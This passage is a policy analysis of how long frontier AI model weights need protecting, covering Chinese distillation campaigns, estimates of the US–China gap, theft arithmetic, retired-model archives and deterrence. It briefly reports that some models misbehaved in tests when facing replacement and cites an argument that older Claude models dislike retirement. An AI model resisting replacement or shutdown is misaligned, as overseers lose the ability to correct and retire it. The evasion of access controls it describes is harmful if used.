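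The agencies describe a well-organised effort. The companies allegedly buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. They send requests through resellers that hide the customer's identity, or through grey-market proxies called "transfer stations". If an American company blocks one route, software switches to another. The companies also check the quality of the answers in case the American company has tampered with them.

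The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy and that it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost. They advise American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm honest customers whom a developer wrongly suspects.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. Bot Mutiny says they cite the September advisory for this finding. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees also drew on hearings and classified briefings, so they may have evidence the public can't see.

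China rejects the charges. AskFuzz, a news aggregator, reports that Chinese officials accused Washington of seeking AI "hegemonism" and said American companies had done the same. Moonshot denied that it had developed Kimi K3 by distillation and attributed the model to its own advances. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease about China's open-source models.

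Some American companies also have doubts about the campaign. In a letter published in July 2026 and co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, Nvidia's chief executive asked policymakers not to confuse a common research method with unauthorised data collection. Caixin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed hardest for the government's investigation. Both companies would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, while Nvidia sells chips to AI developers of all kinds.

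### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

Neither the agencies' public advisory nor the committees' published findings include an estimate of how much worse the companies' models would be without distillation. The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those are good evidence that the companies thought distillation was worth the effort, but they don't show how much it improved the models.

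The amount of distilled data is a poor guide to how much it improves a model. At a thousand tokens each, 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens, a tiny share of the trillions that developers use to train a large model. But a small amount of very good data can matter a lot late in training. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare the same model trained with and without the distilled data.

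The details of the advisory also need some caution. The agencies list 12 models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek first released R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

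DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million doesn't settle how much of a lead protecting weights preserves either. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek itself said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. They think better algorithms, including distillation, explain at least part of DeepSeek's success.

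TechRadar argues that distillation gets around American chip controls because someone else has already done the expensive work. This argument is more convincing for small models than for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and would have taken a lot of computing power to train, regardless of what data Moonshot used.

Distillation also hasn't closed the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models were closest to the frontier around January 2025, and if the agencies are right, the distillation campaigns continued long after that. Distillation may have kept the gap from growing much larger, but the public evidence can't show whether it saved Chinese developers one month or a year.

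### Why methods are harder to contain than weights

RAND's follow-up study covers techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems substantially better or cheaper, which it calls algorithmic insights. Some improve the main training run, some improve a model afterwards, and others make a finished model run faster or give better answers. With input from 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal or leak such insights, compared with 38 for weights.

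The biggest difference between weights and algorithmic insights is size. Limits on outgoing data protect weights because the files are enormous, but some valuable insights take only a few sentences to explain. Even under the SL4 limit, a thief could get a short description of a new training method out in about a second. Workshop participants said that even an insight as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

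Insights also exist in many places, including code and people's memories, and a thief needs access to only one of those places. The experts rated human spying and other non-cyber routes highly feasible even for the weakest attackers, partly because employees may reveal something by accident.

A developer can also reveal an idea by selling a product that uses it, because outsiders can sometimes work out a method from a model's answers or speed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, as an idea that competitors could easily notice and copy. Other training tricks can't be detected from the product.

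RAND proposes five levels of protection for insights, matched to the same five levels of attacker. The main defence is to divide up the information so that fewer people know the whole method and fewer computers hold it. The first two levels are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying data, a programme against insider threats and separate network segments. The top two could require isolated buildings and government-style vetting.

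A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. RAND's example is a company with SL4 for weights and only SL2 for insights, which makes sense if spies are more likely to go after the weights. But this leaves a large gap if the goal is to deny rival states a lead, because a stolen method can improve every model a rival trains from then on, while stolen weights give it one model. If a rival had learned how to train models on human feedback before researchers published the technique, it could have made all its later language models easier to use. The rival would still need the chips, data and engineers to apply the method.

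### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Most estimates start with an open-weight model's score and look for the date when a closed model first reached it. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so these estimates also give a rough idea of the gap between the two countries. The main differences are in the tests:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days it took open-weight models to reach earlier frontier scores.
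- The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists separate estimates for particular skills, including one for hacking from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a statistical method that takes the difficulty of each task into account. On its scale, 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.
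- AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, uses short hacking exercises and longer simulated attacks.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares how long a task models can complete, measured by the evaluation group METR. Closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones, and the length they can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Growing by a factor of 1.74 at that pace takes 4.4 months.

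| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo, an American open-weight model from Amazon | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
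| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The shorter estimates may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for tests they can see. CAISI found a similar discrepancy with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a private CAISI test GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

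Gaps expressed as percentages are even less useful. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3%. These figures depend heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's Mythos Preview by less than one percentage point on one set of school-level mathematics problems, but by 38 points on rewriting software in another programming language.

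The gap in hacking ability has been especially uneven. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). In July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a British and American test on which the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). AISI nevertheless thinks the gap has narrowed from the six to ten months it was for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

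Rivals are further behind the models that developers haven't released. Mythos Preview gives some idea of how much further, because CAISI tested it while Anthropic was still withholding it from the public. On a test of building working exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21, the publicly available GPT-5.5 scored 41, and Mythos Preview scored 57, so GLM-5.2 trailed the restricted model by nearly twice as many points as it trailed the public one.

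Chinese developers have unreleased models too, so the gap between the countries' best internal models depends on how long each side waits to release its models. If Chinese models come out four months after equally capable American ones, and American developers wait three months to release a model while Chinese developers wait one, the gap between internal models is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months.

### How many months does theft gain?

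Let G be the gap in months between the developer training a model and the rival matching it by other means. Let d be the time from training to theft, and u the time the rival needs to put the stolen model to use. The rival then gains:

G − d − u months, or nothing if the result is negative

If a rival is eight months behind, steals a model one month after training and takes two months to prepare it, the rival has a model of that quality in month three instead of month eight, a gain of five months. A rival three months behind gains nothing, because its own equal model is ready at the same time. The estimates above range from about three to ten months, so theft on the same schedule would gain a rival between zero and seven months.

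A single theft helps the rival only until month eight, when it would have had an equal model anyway, unless it uses the extra time to get further. But if it can steal every new model on the same schedule, it stays three months behind instead of eight. A spy who remains inside a developer's network therefore threatens a lead more than a one-off break-in does.

### What if the stolen model speeds up research?

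Suppose the stolen model doubles the rival's research speed during the five months the rival gains. The rival does ten months of research in five, so by month eight it is five months further along than it would have been. The head start ends when the rival catches up with the stolen model, but the rival keeps this extra progress. If the extra research produces a better research model, the gain could keep growing.

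The developer has the same model and can use it from the start. If the model also doubles the developer's speed, the developer does 16 months of normal research in those eight months. The rival would then be 16 months of normal research behind without the theft, but is 11 months behind with it. Protecting the weights therefore preserves five months of the lead, although the lead grows from its original eight months either way.

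A shortage of chips would shrink the rival's gain. In the earlier example, the developer spends 10% of its research time waiting for experiments and the rival spends half. To double the developer's overall speed, the model must make the rest of its work 2.25 times as fast. The same model would make the rival's research only about 1.4 times as fast, so the theft would add about 1.9 months of progress instead of five. If the rival also had to divert a fifth of its chips from experiments to run the model, the gain would fall to about 0.9 months.

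A rival may not need to steal a model's weights to speed up its research if the model is on sale. The US agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for its own software development. The gain from theft is therefore largest for an internal model that no customer can use.

Closing the other routes would make weights more valuable to steal. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of chip controls and the crackdown on distillation. With the same three-month delay, theft would gain China six months if the gap were nine months, but nothing if it were three. If the United States blocks distillation, China would probably try harder to steal American developers' weights.

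## How long must weights stay protected under each goal?

A rival state no longer benefits from stealing a model once it is about to have an equal one. A terrorist group may find the same model useful for years, because the group's plans don't depend on what the best laboratories can do. This suggests that weights need moderate protection for a long time to prevent misuse, and very strong protection for a short time to preserve a lead. The pattern fits some biological abilities, but it doesn't hold when other developers publish equally dangerous models within months.

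### What ends the protection period?

To prevent misuse, weights must stay protected until someone publishes an equally dangerous model, so that nobody needs to steal one, or until society's defences improve enough that the model can no longer help anyone cause a catastrophe. In the earlier notation, the stolen model's ability, W, stays roughly fixed. The best alternative, A, improves over time, and better defences raise T, the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Secrecy stops helping when A reaches T or when T passes W.

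Only the second ending removes the danger. If someone publishes an equally dangerous model first, attackers get the ability anyway, and the developer's security will only have delayed them.

For lead denial, the weights must stay protected until a rival could build an equal model as soon as it could put a stolen one to use. In the earlier example, the rival is eight months behind and needs two months to prepare a stolen model, so the weights must stay secret for six months.

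The period can also end early if the stolen model no longer matters, for instance because the two sides reach an agreement. Anthropic says developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, similarly distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A policy aimed at the frontier covers whichever models are currently the best, which few organisations can afford to train. A policy aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, has to cover every model that reaches that level, and such models get cheaper every year.

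### Does a model stay dangerous after its developer moves on?

In the 2024 interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value when the next generation of models arrives. Nevo answered that it depends on what the defender fears. In competition between countries, it matters that newer models surpass the stolen one, though the theft might still give the thief years of advantage. But if someone can use a model "to do something terrible", they can still do it after the developer has built a better one.

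The argument about misuse is sound over the few months Nevo mentions, because a better model in the developer's data centre doesn't make a pathogen less deadly. Over several years, however, it holds only if no other developer publishes an equally dangerous model and defences don't catch up.

Protecting weights is unlikely to prevent non-state misuse for long, because training costs are falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) finds that better training methods have two effects. They bring a given ability within reach of more people (the access effect), and they let the biggest spenders reach new abilities (the performance effect). The biggest spenders will therefore probably discover dangerous abilities first, and others will get them later.

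Suppose training a dangerous model takes $100 million of computing, and that cost keeps halving every eight months. It falls to $12.5 million after two years and to about $550,000 after five. A group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo could then afford the computing, though it would still need data and skilled engineers. Even if every leading developer kept its weights secret, that protection would probably not last for decades.

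Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could track large stockpiles at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise argues that restricting what models can do becomes less feasible as development gets cheaper.

Nevo's estimate of "years of advantage" for a rival state now looks too high for China, since most estimates put Chinese models three to ten months behind American ones. It could still be right for a country with a much weaker AI industry, or for a thief who uses the model to speed up their own research. Denying a rival the lead can require protecting a model's weights even after the developer's next model comes out, because the rival still gains from an older American model if it beats the rival's own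 best one.

### How does risk build up over time?

The earlier formula for repeated attempts also works for years. With a yearly chance of theft p, the chance of at least one theft in t years is:

1 − (1 − p)^t

A model with a 5% yearly chance of theft has about a 23% chance of being stolen within five years, while one with a 20% yearly chance has only about an 11% chance within six months. This table gives more combinations, and all its numbers are illustrative.

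| Yearly chance of theft | 3 months | 6 months | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 5% | 11% | 36% | 67% |

A long protection period calls for stronger security, even if the attackers stay the same. To hold the five-year risk of theft to 11%, for example, a developer would have to cut the yearly chance from 5% to about 2.2%. Preventing misuse is commonly considered the easier goal because the attackers are weaker, but the difficulty also depends on how long the weights must stay protected.

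An early theft also gives a thief more time with a model while it is still dangerous. Averaged over all outcomes, including those with no theft, a thief would have the first model for about seven months of its five-year period and the second for about ten days of its six-month period. Some of that time may be harmless. If a group needs a year to turn the model's advice into a weapon, it gains nothing from stealing the model in the final year, and leaving out that year lowers the first model's risk from 23% to about 19%.

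The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which is optimistic for a defence that nobody updates. Suppose the chance starts at 2% and doubles each year as attackers get better tools. After five years the total risk is about 51%, compared with about 10% if the chance had stayed at 2%. Anthropic plans to keep or improve its current protections, but if attackers improve, the yearly risk will stay constant only if the protections get stronger.

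### Why cyber defences may catch up sooner than biological ones

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in a model and when it becomes widely available. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. How much they can achieve depends on the kind of attack.

In cybersecurity, defenders can use the new model to look for flaws in their own software, which they know better than attackers do, and distribute fixes over the internet. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that defenders have made similar use of earlier automated tools. These tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and they became a standard part of defence even though anyone could download them.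 The paper admits that the transition was painful and that teenagers brought down major websites during it.

This is a partial exception to Nevo's argument, because a developer's next model can find and fix flaws that the stolen one would have exploited. Toner thinks using newer models to defend against older ones can partly work in some cases. But fixes protect only the people who install them, as the WannaCry attack showed. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be especially exposed.

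Nevo is more worried about the near term. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo calls cyberattacks the most imminent risk and expects AI to favour attackers until defenders catch up. Nevo also thinks models that let even an unskilled person compromise a whole business network could spread within a year. If so, keeping weights secret for even a few months could prevent a lot of damage.

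Biological defences take longer because most of them are physical. Toner, who isn't a biosecurity expert, suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks and developing vaccines or antivirals that work against many pathogens. Governments could extend screening fairly quickly, but a new vaccine has to be tested in trials and made in factories. A newer AI model might design the vaccine in a day without shortening either step much.

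Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful, because a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make all three harder to obtain now. AI may be reducing the need for practical skill. Nevo says models can already work with cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments ordered over the internet, to design and make potentially concerning products without human involvement. Nevo also says RAND's tests show models getting closer to synthesising pathogens on their own.

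Suppose that someone publishes an equally dangerous model nine months after a developer trains its own, that cyber defences take 18 months to catch up with the model's abilities, and that biological defences take five years. These numbers are also illustrative.

| Ability | Dangerous period if the weights leak at once | Dangerous period if they stay secret | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 18 months | 9 months | 50% |
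| Biological weapons | 60 months | 51 months | 15% |

Secrecy saves nine months in both cases, but in biology it still leaves more than four years in which anyone can download a model with the ability but defences aren't ready. Those months may still be worth more in biology, where one attack could kill far more people. They would be worth most if governments used them to build defences.

Developers can lengthen the biological period by keeping dangerous abilities out of the models they publish. Anthropic already withholds protein design and some other research biology abilities from general users of its most capable model, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). When a developer restricts an ability, theft may remain the only way for outsiders to get it long after the model's release. The weights then need protection until a published model has the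 same ability.

### When does the pattern reverse?

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the same model can end both protection periods. If a Chinese company matches an American model after eight months and publishes its own weights a month later, the misuse period lasts nine months. The lead denial period lasts six, assuming again that China would need two months to use a stolen copy. If non-state groups have a 5% yearly chance of stealing the weights, their chance during the misuse period is about 4%. If states, which are stronger attackers, have a 20% yearly chance, their chance during the lead denial period is about 11%.

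Preventing misuse can even require a shorter period of protection than denying a rival state a lead. An open-weight model might match the American model in biology but remain worse at AI research. Terrorists would then have no reason to steal the American model for its biology capabilities, but a rival state would still want it for AI research.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that open-weight developers may discover a dangerous ability only after publishing a model, when it is too late to recall it. They recommend evidence of safety before release. If leading open-weight developers followed that advice, or stopped publishing their best models, the time weights must stay protected to prevent misuse could again be years.

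Kapoor and Narayanan see the short gap as a reason to invest in defences rather than try to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. They think restrictions can delay the spread by a few months at most, and that a government determined to delay it longer would need increasingly intrusive controls. Toner agrees that restrictions won't stop the spread in the long run, but supports limited efforts to delay it because that gives defenders time. Protecting weights is one of the less intrusive ways to delay the spread, since it restricts thieves rather than users or other developers.

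Lead denial works differently for a model that automates AI research, because a rival that steals it keeps the extra progress after its head start ends. Anthropic says that automated AI research alone could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. The weights may need to stay secret for only six months, but a theft during that time could have effects that last much longer.

A developer that wants to preserve a lead has to keep its strongest defences running continuously, even though each model's weights need them for only six months. As soon as one model stops needing protection from states, its successor needs it. If a state has a 20% chance of stealing a model each year, it has a 67% chance of stealing at least one in five years.

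### Retired models and forgotten copies

A developer that replaces a model usually keeps the weights. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a retired model as one that is no longer available, so users' requests to it fail. Retirement stops customers from misusing the model, but a thief who copies the weights could still misuse it.

*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) commits Anthropic to preserving the weights of every model it has released, and of models it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wanted to be able to make old models available again for researchers and users who value them. It also mentioned that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and, most speculatively, that models might have interests of their own.

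Anthropic's commitment doesn't set a security level for the stored weights. These include internal models that may never have been available to the public, and some could be more dangerous than any model on sale when Anthropic retires them. The commitment also doesn't say who would guard the weights if Anthropic failed, and its security team might leave before a buyer took over.

Archived weights should be easier to defend than weights in use, because most of the difficulty of SL5 comes from giving researchers and customers access. A developer can keep the archive on an encrypted disk in a guarded vault, with no network connection, and require several people to open it. If this cut the yearly chance of theft to 0.2%, the risk over 20 years would be about 4%. At 5% a year on a connected server, it would be about 64%.

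That advantage disappears if the model stays in service. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but still offers it to paying subscribers and, on request, to software developers, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Opus 3 dates from March 2024, so today's open-weight models are almost certainly more capable, and a theft would probably add little danger. Keeping a future model in service after retirement would be riskier if it had biological abilities that no open-weight model had matched.

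Developers may face growing pressure to keep such models running. Writing for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) objects to retiring models in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* and argues that many older Claude models strongly dislike being retired. A developer who agrees could keep a dangerous old model running inside the company or on an isolated network, though this would cost more than storing it.

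Backups and checkpoints are easier to overlook. RAND recommends regular backups of weights in secure locations, which protect against accidental loss but give thieves more places to look. A checkpoint from late in training may have nearly all the finished model's abilities. If the developer saved it before teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, a thief wouldn't need to remove the refusals. Developers should list every copy, protect each one as well as the finished model, and delete those they don't need. Anthropic's promise allows these deletions, since it covers models rather than every checkpoint.

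### Encrypted weights can be stolen now and opened later

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit. A thief who copies an encrypted file can't run the model, but can keep the file and wait. The thief might later bribe someone for the key, find it in an old backup or discover a mistake in how the developer used the encryption. Future quantum computers might also break some of the methods companies use to exchange keys.

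Limits on outgoing data no longer help at that point. The weights may fill terabytes, but a key is a few dozen bytes long, so an employee could write it on paper.

Waiting hurts a rival state more than a terrorist group. If a thief who has copied the encrypted weights has a 3% chance of getting the key each year, the chance is about 1.5% over six months and 14% over five years. A developer can reduce this risk by re-encrypting its own copy with a new key and destroying every copy of the old key, so that the thief has to break the encryption itself. A developer should do this immediately if it discovers such a theft, and regularly if it keeps a long-term archive, since it may never learn that someone has copied the file.

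### When can a developer lower its protection?

The EU's Code of Practice gives the clearest rule. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a company that signs the Code must secure a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A company that promises to preserve its models can't end this duty by deleting them, so it will mostly depend on the Code's exemption for models less capable than one that anyone can download.

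The exemption compares models' capabilities without singling out the dangerous ones. An old model could be worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at designing pathogens, especially if the downloadable model's developer had removed biological data from its training. A developer should therefore compare the two models separately in each dangerous field, with both models' safeguards removed.

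It should also test the old model with current tools, because a test from the year of release may understate what a thief could do with the weights today. Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make public models much better at hacking, and the same techniques would work on a stolen one. W can therefore rise even after a developer retires a model.

Before lowering protection, a developer that cares about both goals needs to check that rivals already have an equally capable model and that theft would no longer give terrorists or criminals a dangerous new ability. An old model may also reveal secrets about newer ones, for example if they share an architecture or the developer trained them on the same internal documents. If any of this is uncertain, the developer can move the weights to offline storage, which frees its expensive protected servers for newer models without making the old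 one easier to steal.

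## Is denying rival states a lead a sound goal?

Denying rival states a lead is a sound goal if someone uses the time gained to make AI safer or negotiate limits, but it is much harder to defend if the leader uses that time only to get further ahead. Protecting weights is one of the less provocative ways to keep a lead, but a rival that can't see inside a secret project may still fear the worst.

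### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for denying rival states a lead in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the essay's claim that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Aschenbrenner thought the survival of the free world was at stake, and that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down and make its systems safe.

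Theft reduces the time a lead gives the leader to test and fix its models. In the earlier example, a rival is eight months behind if it has to build its own models and three months behind if it can steal each new one. The leader could therefore spend up to eight months on this work before the rival drew level, but only up to three if its weights kept leaking.

A lead over China doesn't give a developer time to slow down if an American competitor is two weeks behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI developers that they may soon need to slow down, but that no company can risk doing it alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if chip export controls and very strong weight security kept the United States ahead, its government could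 regulate all the frontier developers at home without fearing that foreign ones would overtake them, at least for a while. This is probably the best argument for denying rival states a lead, though it depends on the government regulating.

In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026), Dario Amodei says his primary concern is that authoritarian governments will build models stronger than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or impose extreme repression. His second concern is misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks. He adds that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

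The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* objects that Anthropic sells its own models for American government and defence use. It concludes that Anthropic's complaint is about the wrong state having the capability, which may be good US policy but "is not a safety argument". This objection is fair when applied to military advantage. The argument that a lead gives the country in front more time does concern safety, but it works only if that country is also more careful than its rivals.

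A lead can also help in negotiations, because a rival that is behind has more to gain from limits on everyone, and the leader has something to offer. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using access to advanced chips as the main incentive for countries to accept inspections. But a country that is ahead has less reason to accept limits itself.

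### Does protecting a lead speed up a race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show why racing looks attractive. The numbers are one country's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

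The paper argues that this leaves out most of the costs. A race makes it more likely that developers lose control of an AI system, that whoever controls the system abuses it, or that a frightened rival starts a war to stop the project. Suppose these risks cut the payoff from racing alone to 2, and from racing against each other to 1. Racing is then the better choice only if the rival is more than 50% likely to race. A country that convinces its rival it will hold back can therefore make restraint the better choice for both.

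Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's 2025 view that a race had not begun looks harder to maintain now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The software developer Willison puts the number of signatures at 1,324. The employees would need the government's help less if each company felt free to slow down by itself.

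Protecting weights is different from racing, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing country as one whose main goal in AI development is to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the best people at every kind of mental work. Such a country has reason to try to slow its competitors and to avoid slowing itself. Weight security slows competitors, but at SL4 or SL5 it also slows the developer, so a government that cared only about speed would be tempted to skip it. A developer whose models keep leaking also has less freedom to pause, because a thief can continue from the same point.

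Talk of a race can still do damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI and other companies have opposed regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. If governments accept that reasoning for safety rules too, they will preserve a lead but give up its main benefit.

### Who would hold the power?

A well-protected lead could leave one company or government with far more power than anyone else. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports Sacks's charge that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get regulations that only Anthropic can easily meet. Another critic, Baker, relying partly on second-hand remarks, says Amodei wants only Anthropic and the US government to decide who gets extremely powerful AI. Amodei answers that Anthropic has never asked for a ban on open-weight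 models and that safety tests should exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

Limiting what the people in charge can do with a model is a better remedy for one state's dominance than a theft that gives a second state the same model. The theft would give the public no more control than before, and it would create another copy that someone could lose. Anthropic recommends that safeguards bind even a developer's chief executive. Requiring several people's approval helps restrain those in charge only if the approvers don't all answer to the same boss.

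### What open-weight advocates want instead

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter that defended distillation, also challenges the idea that keeping the best model secret makes a country a leader. In it, more than 200 companies and other organisations argue that America will lead if AI spreads into its factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. On this view, a country can have the world's strongest model and still fall behind if too few people can afford to use it or adapt it to their work.

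The signatories also argue that open weights improve security. They say closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open weights, they argue, let many researchers look for problems and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They admit that nobody can recall a published model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* makes the milder claim that open and closed models do different jobs and that a healthy industry needs both.

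Amodei agrees that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main worry is biology, because defences there take a long time to build. He wants developers to test each model first and use the results to decide whether to release it.

The letter doesn't settle whether developers should protect the weights they choose to keep private. OpenAI and Google signed it and still keep their strongest models closed. The risk of a breach is a reason to publish models that are safe to publish and to improve security for dangerous ones.

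### What happens to countries that depend on foreign models?

A US restriction on AI models has already affected America's allies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to get licences before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

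Most countries don't hold the lead in AI. Woodward and Rogoyski say the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and that the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that could just afford a frontier model today would need 8 to 43 times as much in three years. Most countries can't catch up, so the paper recommends guarantees of access, running models on local machines, pooling resources with neighbours and keeping open-weight models as a backup.

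That backup is also politically risky. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and some US officials have reportedly considered banning American companies from using them. An ally that relies on such a model to defend its hospitals or power companies could face similar pressure not to use it.

The June order restricted who could use the models, while weight security restricts who can copy them. A developer with secure weights can let an ally's government use a model without giving it a file it might lose. But the ally still depends on a service that Washington can cut off within days. Belfield's answer is for the United States and its allies to develop frontier AI together. He expects a joint project to be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single state or company. It would also give more countries a reason to protect the weights, though spies would have more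 governments and contractors to target, as they did with the F-35.

### Deterrence instead of secrecy

A secure lead might also provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang build their *Superintelligence Strategy* around this possibility:

1. A state that thinks its rival is about to build superintelligence expects the rival to dominate it.
2. It would sooner attack the project than accept that.
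3. AI projects are easy to disrupt, so each side can stop the other.
4. Both sides know this, so neither makes a bid for dominance.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible attacks escalate from spying and secret sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally physical strikes on data centres and power supplies. Terrorists don't respond to threats like these, so to stop them the paper proposes non-proliferation, which means tracking AI chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models.

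The threat of sabotage changes how much security each goal needs. Weights must still be safe from terrorists and insiders, which suggests about SL3, but against a superpower the threat takes the place of SL5. Some spying even helps, because a state that can see its rival isn't close to superintelligence has less reason to attack.

SL5 might then make a crisis worse. An isolated, heavily guarded site keeps out saboteurs as well as thieves. A frightened rival that could neither steal the weights nor sabotage the project might go straight to a missile strike. This drawback of very strong security applies mainly to projects that a rival believes could make it powerless.

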